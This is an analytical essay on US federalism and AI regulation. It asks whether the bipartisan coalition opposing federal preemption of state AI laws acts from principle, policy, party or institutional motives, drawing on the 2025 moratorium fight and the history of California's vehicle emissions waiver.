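# How durable are coalitions for AI oversight built on instrumental federalism?

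## What does it mean to support state power for instrumental reasons?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence, and states have begun to write their own. Since 2025 the Trump administration, its allies in Congress and much of the AI industry have tried to override those state laws. A coalition of conservative Republicans, progressive Democrats, state legislators and state attorneys general has resisted. Its members rarely agree on much else, and nobody knows how many would defend the states if their own side controlled the federal government. Some evidence may come soon, because Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

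Federalism is the American system of dividing power between the national government and the states. Politicians practise instrumental federalism when they support state or federal authority because it helps them win something else, such as a policy or an advantage for their party. Principled federalism means holding a view on which level of government should decide a matter, and keeping that view even when it leads to an outcome one dislikes. The difference is hard to see from outside because both kinds of politician can make the same arguments in public.

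### How the Constitution divides authority

The Constitution lists the powers of Congress. The Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people, so Washington has no general authority to govern, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains. The states do have such an authority, called the police power, which lets them regulate for health, safety and welfare without a specific grant of power. But Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and courts have read that power broadly. Congress and the states can therefore usually both regulate a product sold across state lines, as most AI is.

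The Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly, in a statute's text, or by implication. Implied preemption happens when federal rules fill a field so completely that they leave states no room, when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. As an example of two laws nobody could obey at once, the Supreme Court once described a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. Courts decide all preemption cases by asking what Congress intended. They have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but they have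 applied that presumption inconsistently.

A president acting alone can do much less. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares American state laws with Chinese practice, notes that preempting a state AI law generally takes an act of Congress. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it set up a task force to litigate and tied certain federal funds to the content of states' AI statutes, though the Supreme Court has held that Washington may not use funding conditions to coerce a state. So most of the fight has been about what Congress will do.

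The anti-commandeering rule also restricts Congress, because it bars the federal government from ordering state officials to carry out federal policy. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The government had defended the statute as ordinary preemption. The majority answered that preemption needs a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors" (quoted by SCOTUSblog), and that this statute directly commanded the states.

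Lawyers disagree about whether a bare ban on state AI laws would fail the same test. Riggs, writing on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, thinks it would not. Riggs sees the problem with the betting statute as that it made states keep penalizing people under state law while imposing no federal liability itself. Just Security, a law and policy site, published the opposite argument. On that view, airline deregulation regulated private activity because it gave carriers a federal right to set fares and routes free of state interference, while the AI ban Congress considered in 2025 gave private firms no comparable right. No court has had to settle the matter, because the ban never became law.

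### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report any serious safety incident to state officials within 48 hours. This deadline is hypothetical, but it falls between two real ones. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

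Congress could set a national deadline of 72 hours and let states require faster reports. This is floor preemption, a federal minimum that states may exceed with stricter rules. The 48-hour rule would stand, but a state rule that gave developers a week would be preempted. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health nonprofit, explains that the Clean Water Act works this way, letting states set water standards that are tougher than the federal ones but not weaker.

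Congress could also make 72 hours the shortest deadline anyone may impose. This would be ceiling preemption, a federal rule that bars states from being stricter. It would override the 48-hour rule and give developers an extra day, but they would still have to report.

A moratorium is a ban on state AI laws for a set number of years, and the 2025 version put no federal rules in their place. A state with a 48-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents could not have enforced it, Congress would have set none, and a developer could have kept an incident to itself. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reproduces the text that the House put in its 2025 budget bill, which barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or related systems for ten years. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, one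 exception let states keep enforcing laws whose primary purpose and effect was to clear legal obstacles to AI. The ban was therefore roughly a ceiling on state regulation set at zero, since states could loosen rules but not tighten them.

*Null Preemption* (Nash 2010) gave this arrangement its name after federal officials blocked state rules on car emissions while declining to write their own. The federal government chooses not to regulate, then stops the states from choosing differently. Nash argues that whether to regulate and who should decide are separate questions. Someone can think AI needs no rules and still think that Congress should not impose that view on California. He allows exceptions, such as when federal regulation would cost more than it gains and state regulation would impose heavy costs on other states. Supporters of an AI moratorium can make an argument of that kind, since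 a rule in one large state may in practice bind developers everywhere.

The usual argument for a ceiling is that firms selling nationally would otherwise face fifty sets of rules. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, takes this argument seriously but thinks it ignores how often regulators get things wrong. A ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time, and if that institution is captured by industry or works from outdated information, nobody else can correct its mistakes. Under a floor, states can correct them by setting stricter rules. Floors are also the usual practice in the United States, and Buzbee (2009) calls ceilings "far less common".

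Recent proposals mix these forms. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Its sponsors want uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting at the most advanced AI developers to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A senator who voted against a moratorium that included no federal rules to replace state laws has not taken a position on either bill.

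### Four motives

A principled defender of the states thinks they are the right place to decide about AI, even after losing the argument there. An old theory supports this position. According to Gardner's *The Theory and Practice of Contestatory Federalism*, James Madison thought that divided power protects liberty only while national and state governments keep contesting each other's reach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a modern version in 2017, after the parties had switched positions on state power following Trump's first election. It called for a balance based on limited government and individual liberty, whichever party gained. A principled defender need not side with the states every time. Such a person could follow Nash, reject every moratorium, and accept some ceilings that come with real federal rules.

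People with a policy motive back whichever level of government is more likely to adopt the rule they want. Fallon (2017) writes in *Federalism as a Constitutional Concept* that debates about federalism sound constitutional, but policy concerns nearly always exert "a dominating influence".

The party motive is to back whichever level of government one's own party controls. Bulman-Pozen's *Partisan Federalism* (2014) gives the fullest account of it. She argues that states resist Washington because the other party runs it, not because of anything inherent in being a state. Her examples include the Republican officials in 27 states who sued in 2010 over the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. No Democratic state official joined them. She adds that partisanship is not the only reason states act.

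Officials with an institutional motive defend state authority because they hold state office, whatever their party. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) seems to be an example. In May 2025 it wrote to a House committee to oppose the ten-year moratorium, which would have taken power from the legislators it represents (NCSL, 2025). Attorneys general of both parties also opposed the moratorium that month (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*). Some scholars doubt that this motive is strong. Bulman-Pozen cites the constitutional scholar Daryl Levinson, who argues that courts and commentators wrongly treat governments as rival empire-builders.

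The table shows what each motive would lead a politician to do, assuming the politician now defends state AI laws and wants strict rules.

| Motive | The White House changes hands | Congress changes hands | The federal rule on offer becomes stricter than the state's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled | Keeps defending the states | Keeps defending the states | Keeps defending the states |
| Policy | Moves toward Washington if the new president makes strict rules likelier | Moves toward Washington if the new majority would pass strict rules | Backs the federal rule |
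| Party | Backs Washington if own party won, the states if it lost | Same, with mixed loyalties if the parties split control | Depends on which party is offering it |
| Institutional | Keeps defending the states while in state office | Keeps defending the states while in state office | Accepts a floor, resists a ceiling |

In the last column of the policy row, a politician who wants light rules would do the reverse and turn to the states as Washington grew stricter. The party row is less clear-cut under divided government, which begins in January 2027. A Democrat with a party motive will then have reason to trust bills that come out of Congress and to shield the states from a Republican president's agencies. The principled and institutional rows differ very little, and often the only way to tell those two motives apart is to see whether a governor's position changes after becoming a senator.

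### Why one vote says little about motive

On July 1, 2025 the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, cautions against reading the vote as near-unanimous support for state power. In its account, the proposal failed because of how its drafters had shaped it to fit budget reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass certain fiscal measures by simple majority, and many of the 99 senators may like the idea of preemption. A Democrat who wanted strict AI rules that summer had reasons of principle, policy and party to vote the same way, so the vote is not evidence for one of these motives over the others.

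Politicians' statements are no easier to interpret. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that states could not suspend protections such as her state's law against unauthorized AI copies of artists' voices while they waited for a federal law, the National Law Review reported. She was resisting a proposal from her own party, which is evidence against a simple party motive. But either a wish to protect musicians or a principled objection to leaving a legal gap would explain her words. She also seems to have accepted that a federal law might one day preempt Tennessee's, so she is unlikely to defend state power in every case.

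The same problem affects some of the evidence for the party motive. The Republican officials who sued over the Affordable Care Act were opposing a Democratic president, but many also disliked the law, so their lawsuits fit a policy motive about as well as a party one.

Cases where the motives conflict are more useful, as the invented reporting rule shows. Suppose a Democratic attorney general in the state with the 48-hour deadline wants fast reporting. If a Democratic Congress offered a 72-hour ceiling, party loyalty would be the only reason to accept, since the ceiling would weaken the rule and take away the state's power. If a Republican Congress offered a 24-hour ceiling, policy would be the only reason to accept. If a Democratic Congress offered the 24-hour ceiling, party and policy would both favor it while principle and office would both count against it, so a refusal would mean that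 the attorney general had some motive other than policy or party.

Politicians have several motives at once, and when these conflict, their choice mostly shows which one mattered more on that occasion. They can also avoid choosing by staying silent, or by claiming, when it suits them, that AI is a national security matter and was always a federal responsibility. A single case is therefore weak evidence of whether their support for state power is instrumental. The older fights over car emissions, marijuana and guns are more useful because control of Washington changed several times during them, and the same people had to choose again between state and federal power.

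### What "durable" can mean

The coalition for state AI laws could last in more than one way. Its present members might stay, so that the senators and attorneys general who opposed the moratorium in 2025 would also oppose a ceiling in 2028. Or the members might change while enough votes remained to block preemption. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so any 41 can stop one, even if they are a different 41 from last time. A reconciliation bill avoids that requirement, so opponents need a majority to stop it.

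The states might also keep their authority with hardly any coalition defending it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes the survival of state AI laws to the lack of a federal statute displacing them, and Congress can fail to pass one for many reasons, including disagreement over its contents. Conversely, every member of the coalition could hold firm in Congress while courts sided with the administration's task force or states dropped their laws to keep federal money.

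If everyone in a coalition supported state power out of party loyalty, many members would leave each time control of Washington changed, but politicians from the party that had just lost power would have reason to replace them. The coalition might therefore keep enough votes even if its membership kept changing.

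## Who defends state AI laws, and what reasons do they give?

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on May 22, 2025, as a short provision in President Trump's budget bill. The vote was 215 to 214, and only Republicans voted yes. Members never voted on the moratorium by itself, and some had not noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had missed it and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill. According to StateScoop, supporters of the moratorium argued that fragmented state rules would hold back American firms competing with China.

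In the Senate, drafters had to make the moratorium look like a budget measure, so they tied it to broadband money. A state that took a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. In late June they also cut the term from ten years to five, according to CIO Dive. By then the opposition was bipartisan. On June 18, Marsha Blackburn and the Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell held a press briefing against the provision with their states' attorneys general, one a Republican and the other a Democrat (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025). On July 1 the Senate struck the provision 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the campaign for it, voted with the majority once he had lost.

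Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Duball reports in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that Trump had made no direct public statement about the moratorium during the summer. On November 18 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." But the defense bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it. Congress passed it in December without the AI provision.

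### The executive order and the lawsuits

Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on December 11, 2025, gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to the part of a $42.45 billion federal broadband program not meant for building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states unless they gave up such laws or stopped enforcing them while the grant lasted.

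Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws. He told them to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The White House took a milder tone in the legislative framework it published on March 20, 2026. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, note that the White House now promised to respect traditional state powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and left out the threats about funding. They think the change was mostly in wording, because the framework did not rescind the December order. In their view, the administration discourages states from legislating without taking away their legal power to do so. They cite a Republican's bill in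 Utah that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. It won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. They also cite Arizona, where interest in a bill on labeling deceptive synthetic media faded after the order.

The Utah case is better evidence than the Arizona one, because Ko and Stroud took part in the early discussions of the Arizona bill and say only that the order may partly explain what happened to it.

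The Attorney General set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department intervened against a state AI law for the first time on April 24, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado two weeks earlier over a law meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Officials did not tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the task force's work.

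The department's own complaint argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause by exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument had little to do with federalism. Equal protection binds the federal government as well as the states, so if the department was right, Congress could not have passed the same law either.

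Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, though a federal proposal still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal but is unlikely to be the only reason, since legislators had already postponed the law once, in 2025, after businesses objected.

Minnesota is defending its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, in court. Legislators passed the ban in May 2026 by a combined vote of 197 to 1, and xAI sued in July, five days before the ban took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining a case. *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the statement compared the ban with federal laws against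 the same harm. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that in September a judge refused for the second time to block the ban, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue.

Minnesota's vote came five months after Trump's order, so the order has not frightened states away from AI laws in general. It may still have discouraged the kind of law that failed in Utah, which regulates developers. (A separate Justice Department task force, which Dille (2026) describes in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

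### Governors, attorneys general and legislators

On June 27, 2025, four days before the Senate vote, 17 Republican governors (2025) signed a letter asking congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Party loyalty gave them a reason to keep quiet, and they took care to praise the rest of the budget bill and Trump's plans for American dominance in AI.

Some of the governors' arguments were principled. They asked Congress to let states be "the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be," and thought the Founders would have objected to a ban passed without public debate. They also cared about particular policies, such as an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. And they were defending their own power as governors. Principle, policy or self-interest could each explain the letter, but a party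 motive cannot. Two Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed preemption again in November after Trump had endorsed it, Duball reported. DeSantis had not signed the June letter.

The attorneys general wrote twice. The first letter, in May 2025, had 40 signatories, 37 from states and the others from the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, gave a mostly policy-based reason, that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech," as the Tennessee Attorney General's Office reported in *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). But attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws, so they could also have opposed the moratorium because it would have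 taken work away from their offices.

Their second letter, on November 25, had 36 signatories. The National Association of Attorneys General includes Nevada among them in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, but its page for the letter (2025) has Nebraska instead. If Nevada is correct, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia signed in May but not in November. All but Colorado's were Republicans. Trump had endorsed preemption a week earlier, which may be why some of them didn't sign, but the lists are not proof of that. Ten Republican state attorneys general signed both letters, so most of the Republicans who signed in May did not follow the president.

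State legislators have the clearest institutional motive for defending state AI laws. In June 2025 a bipartisan group wrote that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states," according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. In November another group wrote that it was "essential that states retain the authority to act." Both groups also described harms to children, workers and the elderly.

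The size of the November group is uncertain. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, counts more than 290 signatories from 43 states, but the party breakdown given there (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) adds up to 280. Either figure is under 4 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Republicans then held more than half of those seats but supplied little more than a third of the signatures, which suggests that party mattered too. Advocacy groups were also involved in these letters, and Encode, Common Sense, Americans for Responsible Innovation (MacKenzie's organization) and others organized the one in June. The letters therefore show which legislators agreed when campaigners asked, but they are weaker evidence of how legislators in general feel about their own authority.

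### Members of Congress

On November 20, 2025, Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren (2025) urged their fellow Democrats to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained the moratorium. They accused Trump of "siding with Big Tech and against states' rights." American conservatives have used the phrase "states' rights" far more often than liberals, and Markey and Warren are two of the Senate's most liberal members. But they focused mostly on policy, listing what states might do if Congress left them alone: protect children online, slow rises in electricity prices, limit the environmental damage from data centers and protect workers from dangerous workplace technology. Many Republicans who also opposed the moratorium would reject several items on that list.

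Six days later, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and 80 other House Democrats also called the states "laboratories of democracy." But they objected above all to blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place," and offered to work on federal legislation. They praised SB 53, a 2025 California law on transparency and safety at the largest AI companies, partly because it could fit with a future national standard. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said more bluntly that states had to take the lead because Washington had so far failed to produce a suitable law. He was defending the states as a substitute for Congress, so he might well stop if Congress passed a law he liked.

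It is hard to tell from these Democrats' letters whether their motive is policy or party. Matsui and colleagues cited a Gallup finding that 80 percent of American adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. That finding supports regulation, but it gives no reason to prefer state rules to federal ones.

The Republicans who broke with their leaders are often called populists, meaning here that they distrust large companies, especially technology companies, more than their party usually has. When the moratorium returned in November, Josh Hawley of Missouri suggested that industry lobbying was behind it, Duball reported. Greene had called the moratorium a violation of states' rights, and Blackburn was mainly worried about leaving a gap in protection for musicians. Only Greene's reason was about federalism itself. Hawley's and Blackburn's reasons would seem to allow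 a federal ceiling if it was tough on the companies.

### Campaigners and companies

On November 19, 2025, more than 250 organizations signed a letter against using the defense bill to preempt state AI laws. The progressive group Demand Progress published it as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signers include child-safety groups, unions and AI safety groups, which want different things from AI law.

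Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media, Fairplay and Mothers Against Media Addiction want to keep state laws because AI chatbots have held sexual conversations with minors and encouraged some to hurt themselves. This part of the coalition seems the least partisan. In June 2025 two socially conservative groups, the Minnesota Family Council and the Institute for Family Studies, opposed the moratorium alongside the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Trump's exception for child-safety laws may have been meant to satisfy these groups. If they accepted a federal law with that exception, it would suggest that they had defended state laws to protect children rather than out of a commitment to federalism.

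The unions included the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union, National Nurses United and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The joint letter also lists the harms that concern their members most directly: automated decisions about hiring and health care, and algorithms that discriminate. Unions have often wanted strong federal labor laws, so a general preference for the states would be surprising. Together, the organizations asked for "both meaningful federal protections and the ability of their states to lead." That amounts to floor preemption. People who want the strictest available rules have good reason to prefer a floor, because they can still win in a state capital after losing in Congress.

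Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed the joint letter. AI safety groups worry about severe harms from the most capable systems, and the letter mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. These dangers cross state borders, so they are an odd reason to prefer state regulation on principle. The groups seem more likely to be defending state laws for policy reasons, because the states were the governments willing to pass safety rules.

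AI companies mostly oppose state AI laws, and xAI has gone furthest. Besides Colorado and Minnesota, it has sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Anthropic is a partial exception. It endorsed SB 53, as Matsui and colleagues pointed out, and in June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year moratorium in the *New York Times*. He called instead for a federal transparency standard, which he was willing to let displace state laws. Matsui and colleagues also counted OpenAI and Meta among the companies that approved of California's approach, but their statements were much less enthusiastic than Anthropic's. OpenAI welcomed the law as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government," which is compatible with hoping for preemption.

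### The principled case for preemption

Before the Constitution, under the Articles of Confederation, states taxed and obstructed one another's trade. The framers responded by giving Congress power over commerce among the states. Someone can reasonably conclude that Congress should be responsible for products sold nationwide, however strictly it decides to regulate them.

AI models seem to fit the argument well. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and offers it everywhere. Training a separate version for each state would rarely make sense, so a developer is likely to follow the strictest rule in any large state. California's rules on development can then determine what Montanans can buy, although they have no vote in California. New York's RAISE Act requires audits and transparency from developers of the most advanced models. Two Republican representatives, Gabe Evans of Colorado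 and Nick Langworthy of New York, complained that it made the state a "de facto national regulator," according to S&P Global. Trump made a similar point in his December order.

Someone who held this view consistently would prefer a strict federal law to a lenient state one. Such a view is principled federalism by the definition used here, as much as a consistent defense of the states would be.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs confined in small pens, although nearly all of the affected farmers were in other states. The justices refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. The ruling weakens the task force's first listed ground for suing, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It doesn't weaken the argument that Congress should act, since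 Congress undoubtedly has the power to do so. Danielle Davis, of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, told Duball that the Justice Department usually enforces standards that Congress has passed, and that here it would be using litigation to create one.

One of the coalition's several answers is that much state AI law has nothing to do with how developers build models. A ban on fake nude images of a state's residents, or a rule about how a state agency uses AI, doesn't affect people in other states. Supporters of preemption partly accept this. Trump made exceptions for child safety and for states' own use of AI, and a House draft of June 2026 would block only state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This argument is much less useful for defending SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do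 regulate developers.

Defenders of those laws can reply that the patchwork is smaller than it sounds. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Two similar laws are a much lighter burden than fifty different ones. But states do not always copy each other, and nothing requires them to.

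The coalition's favorite phrase, "laboratories of democracy," is a weaker defense of state AI laws than it looks. The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country." Supporters of preemption argue that state AI laws don't meet this condition, because California's rules for AI developers affect the whole country.

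Defenders of state AI laws most often argue that Congress has not acted. The governors objected to waiting for federal rules that nobody had written. The attorneys general complained that the moratorium would remove state protections without a workable federal replacement, and Matsui and Reed said much the same. Someone who favors preemption on principle could respond that Congress is entitled to decide that AI needs no rules yet. The governors and the House Democrats argued that Congress should then debate the question openly, not settle it inside a budget or defense bill.

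These are good objections to the moratorium. They are much weaker objections to a federal law that contains real rules and is openly debated, and most of the people who made them could still support such a law. The administration's position is also less principled than the best argument for it. Someone who only thought that Congress should regulate AI would have no reason to specify how burdensome the rules should be, but Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

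## Did the parties change sides on state power over car emissions?

Car emissions are the closest older parallel to the fight over state AI laws. Manufacturers sell one product nationwide, California writes the strictest rules for it, and much of the industry asks Washington for a single standard. The White House has changed parties four times since 2007, and California has lost and regained the power to set its own standards with those changes. The parties' positions have changed much less. Democrats have defended California's power under every president, and Republican officials have mostly opposed it, even when Democrats ran the federal government.

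### California's exception

California issued the first American limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s, because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case nobody else needed to copy. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering rules of their own, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*

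In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California. Judge Beryl Howell explains the exception in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). California must determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and then ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive preemption. The EPA can refuse only if that determination was arbitrary, if the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions," or if the standards conflict with another part of the Clean Air Act. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers.

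Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only without changes, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia now follow at least some of California's standards.

The exception did not start out as a Democratic cause. The only comment on it in the congressional debate came from George Murphy, a Republican senator from California, who asked "that no roadblocks be put in its path."

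### The refusal under Bush

In 2005 California requested a waiver for the first limits on greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA refused on December 19, 2007, under President George W. Bush, and this remains the only time it has turned down a waiver in full. The Congressional Research Service report *California's Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases* mentions press reports from the time that the agency's legal and technical staff had unanimously advised against the refusal.

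In its refusal letter, EPA (2007) argued that greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever cars emit them, so California had no special need for its own rule. It preferred a fuel economy law that Bush had signed that day. The agency expected that law to require 35 miles per gallon in all 50 states, and California's rule to require 33.8 in California and "a patchwork of other states."

Fourteen governors replied in January 2008, including four Republicans: Arnold Schwarzenegger of California, Jodi Rell of Connecticut, Donald Carcieri of Rhode Island and Jim Douglas of Vermont. They accused the EPA of ignoring "the rights of states," according to Clean Energy News' *Text of Letter from Gov. Schwarzenegger and 13 other Governors* (2008). They wrote that there was no patchwork because manufacturers would never have to build more than two kinds of car. They also wrote that if all 19 states that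 had adopted California's rule or were considering it followed through, the rule would cut emissions 85 percent more than the federal law would. Nash later used this episode as his example of null preemption because the federal government had no greenhouse gas standard for cars.

Besides adding his signature, Douglas testified in the Senate against the refusal and later condemned the Bush White House for interfering in the EPA's decision, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Douglas, Welch decry White House interference in tailpipe emission waiver*.

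Other Republicans backed the administration. AP's *EPA chief faces lawmakers* (2008) reported that at the same Senate hearing, Mike Cox, Michigan's Republican attorney general, called for a national standard and complained that California was singling out his state's auto industry. James Inhofe of Oklahoma was the only senator to take the EPA's side.

The four Republican governors were opposing a president of their own party, so a party motive cannot explain what they did. They were defending the power of their own offices, so an institutional motive might explain it, but a policy motive fits the full list of signers better. All fourteen governed states that had adopted California's rule or planned to, and no governor who disliked the rule signed to defend California's right to make it.

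### Obama's grant, and what California gave up

Schwarzenegger asked the new administration to reconsider the day after Barack Obama's inauguration, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Schwarzenegger to Obama* (2009). The EPA granted the waiver in July 2009. In January 2013 it granted another for Advanced Clean Cars, a broader package of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the car dealers' association challenged the 2009 grant in court. Republican states did not join them as parties.

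By then California's dispute with Washington was mostly over, because Obama had agreed to national greenhouse gas standards close to California's. In return the state, which kept its legal authority, agreed to treat any car that met the federal standards as meeting its own. Its willingness to defer to Washington depended on how strict the federal standards were. When the Trump administration proposed to weaken them in 2018, California amended its rules so that only compliance with the Obama-era standards would count.

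Congressional Democrats were prepared to go further on climate policy in general. In June 2009 the House passed a bill, sponsored by Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, that would have created a national market in emission permits and barred states from running their own from 2012 through 2017. This moratorium would not have affected California's power over car emissions. The bill died in the Senate. Markey is now one of the senators who accuse Trump of trampling on states' rights over AI. His two positions are compatible if he objects only to a moratorium without a federal program to replace the state laws, but the 2009 bill shows that he was willing to suspend state laws for a federal policy he wanted.

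### Trump withdraws, Biden restores

In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed withdrawing the part of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and electric vehicles. It withdrew that part in September 2019 under a policy it called "One National Program." California sued, joined by a group of mostly Democratic-led states. Ohio and eleven other states, all with Republican attorneys general, intervened on the federal government's side (Ohio's *Brief of Intervenors*, 2020, cover). Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep cutting emissions.

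Joe Biden's EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. Seventeen Republican attorneys general then went to court to have it struck down.

Republican officials' party and policy interests favored the same position on state power under Trump but conflicted under Biden. Partisan interest should have led Republicans to want more power for the states in 2022, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, but these attorneys general asked for less. Their institutional interest as state officials should also have led them to defend state power, yet they argued that a state had too much. Partisanship may still have played a part, since Democrats ran both California and the EPA, and suing over the waiver hurt both.

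### *Ohio v. EPA* and the equality of states

The main argument in the case, *Ohio v. EPA*, was about federalism. The states argued that the Constitution makes them equal in sovereignty, and that Congress violated this equality by taking away every state's power over car emissions and giving it back only to California. Notice & Comment quoted the opening of their brief, which complained that the law gives a waiver to "California—and only California." Sixteen states had written in an earlier letter to the EPA, which the Ohio Attorney General published, that "the Golden State is not a golden child."

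The principle of equal sovereignty has some support in precedent. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down the formula that had required some states, mostly in the South, to get federal approval for their voting rules. The states in *Ohio v. EPA* wanted the same principle applied to laws that regulate commerce. Defenders of the waiver replied that such laws often affect states unequally, and that Congress had a good reason to treat California differently because it was regulating car exhaust before the federal government did.

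The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the equality claim in April 2024. Ohio (2024) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Congress may give one state a sovereign power that it denies to the rest. The Court declined that December.

Equality alone does not explain what the seventeen states asked for. States could be made equal by letting all fifty set car standards or by letting none do so. The seventeen asked the court to void California's waiver and keep the general ban, which would have taken away California's power over cars without giving Ohio any. Their lawyers could reasonably answer, as a point about remedies, that Congress would never have accepted fifty different standards and that a court should remove the exception rather than the rule. But a state that mainly wanted its own authority back would have had little reason to bring this lawsuit.

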